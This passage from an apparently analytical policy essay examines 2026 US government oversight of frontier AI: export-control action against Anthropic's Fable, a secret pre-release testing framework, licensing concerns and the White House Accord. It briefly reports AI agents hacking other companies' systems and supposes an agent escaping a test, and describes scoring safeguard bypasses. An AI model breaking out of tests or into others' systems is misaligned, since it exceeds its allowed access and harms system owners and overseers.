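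The statute fits better, since a model that outperforms nearly all human hackers is plausibly essential to national security. But Commerce would still have to show that letting somebody use the model is an export. Under the rules, a company that "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code, which suggests that the company has not released the technology to that user.

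Commerce could answer that someone who queries a model often enough may work out the technology behind it, which is roughly what happens in distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay says this argument is unlikely to succeed. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like a program's original code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Commerce has also traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

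Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June. Because the government lifted the controls a week later, a judge may never rule on the challenge. The legal question over the "born secret" rule also went undecided after the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, and officials have been able to invoke that rule ever since.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied, and the next day it opened the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model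 under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. The general release followed on 9 July. Later that month, Google announced that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

The White House said in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented it to a few companies at a meeting and did not let them copy or photograph it, so a developer that wants to follow it has to do so largely from memory. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that firms left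 out of the briefing may not opt in because they know too little about the framework.

People briefed on the document described some of it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 4 August. The document covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. This may matter little at first, since the leading American developers mostly keep their best models closed. But the exclusion is backwards, because testing before release matters more for open models. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

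### How voluntary was it?

Adam Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, thinks the government has in practice created a licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a company that takes part may still share its models with other governments. The last question matters for joint testing with Britain. In September, Anthropic kept a new Mythos model out of UK AISI's pre-release tests, though it is not clear that the framework influenced that decision.

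Conner made the fuller argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he is concerned about the steps in combination. The government blocked one company's models, a second company then accepted a limited launch at the government's request, and officials later cleared that model for general release. He argues that under secret rules, a president could name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other.

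People on the right have drawn the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a "de facto involuntary" system of advance approval.

Kessler's testimony supports them. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the order's procedure. Kessler signs off on export controls, so a company that hears this from him will not feel free to refuse.

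However, GPT-5.6 was in limited release for only 13 days, and the government is not publicly known to have refused any model outright. Companies also benefit from early testing, which can reveal dangerous flaws. The system is probably best described as voluntary for companies that expect to agree with the government.

In some ways it is worse for developers than a licence, which normally comes with a published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal. Voluntary testing did not protect Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If cooperation does not make a sudden ban less likely, developers have less reason to share more than officials request.

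The critics mostly accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wants Congress to create that power, with a transparent process based on technical facts. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a model from older export rules. For decades the government published the strength of encryption that would subject a product to export controls, but kept its assessment methods secret. It could likewise publish the hacking ability that makes a model "covered" without publishing the test questions. This would reduce security very little, and developers would at least know whether they were likely to need a review.

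### Less for outsiders to learn from

In June, the administration also told the AI center to stop publishing its assessment reports. With the benchmarks classified and the framework secret as well, outside researchers have much less information than they had in 2024, when AISI and UK AISI published the methods and scores of their first joint tests.

Secrecy is reasonable for some results. Criminals would learn what to try from a report that a new model can break into a common industrial controller. Companies may also be more open with testers if rivals won't read about their failures. But these are reasons to remove dangerous details, and the 2024 reports show that testers can do that. Researchers need to know how often a test gives the wrong answer and how much a model improves when testers spend longer on it, which wouldn't help an attacker much.

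The gap is most obvious for accidents. The framework has no procedure for companies to publicly report real incidents that their models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. A breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had just shown why such a procedure might be useful. If one company's unreleased agent escapes a test and breaks into someone else's computers, other developers running similar tests would want to know how it happened.

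After the Fable episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for scoring bypasses of safeguards. Each bypass would be scored on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored very low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same thing. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about the score. The scores would carry more weight if someone other than the developers also assigned them.

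In October Reuters reported that officials from the center would move to the White House. The move could give their work more influence. The center's tests of Mythos apparently had little effect on the decision to block it, and officials who work near the president's advisers are harder to ignore. The White House can also settle disputes between the NSA, Commerce and the Treasury, which NIST cannot do.

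Moving the testers into the White House would bring them closer to politics. NIST's measurements are useful partly because nobody expects them to change after an election. A tester in the White House who finds that a favoured company's model is dangerous, or that a disfavoured company's model is safe, will have a harder time saying so. The public may also learn less about the testing, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover White House staff whose only job is to advise the president. Whether the Act would still cover the testers depends on which office they join.

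### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary pledge with Trump after a lunch at the White House. The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. It calls for risk assessments, internal checks and outside reviews of what their models can do, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

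The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to check whether their systems behave as the designers intended, and to try to stop their tools from breaking into other systems. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* links the timing to recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

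These safety promises are broader than anything in NSPM-11 or the executive order. However, the audit standard has a weakness. An auditor who asks only whether a chatbot works as its designers intended would pass one that keeps lonely teenagers talking until three in the morning, if that is what its designers intended.

The accord seems to have no legal force, and Trump presented it as industry self-regulation. It could still have legal effects, because a company that advertises a safety practice and does not follow it may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deception. But the commission would first have to find out that the company had not followed the practice, and a confidential audit would not help it do so.

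Five days after the lunch, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI work, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other members are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research. None of the four runs the Commerce Department, NIST or NSF, where most of the government's open research on AI safety has been done.

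The Force is supposed to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. This gives civil society a role that it did not have under NSPM-11, though officials would consult civil society groups rather than do research with them. If the Force asked a panel of outside groups for joint advice, the advisory committee rules might apply.

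Trump gave the Force no timetable and did not specify its powers. El Cronista found nothing that gives the Force a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has compared its task to the way regulators and banks developed risk models together. But the banks cooperated because Congress had given examiners the power to inspect a bank's books without the bank's consent. Congress has given nobody the same power over an unreleased AI model.
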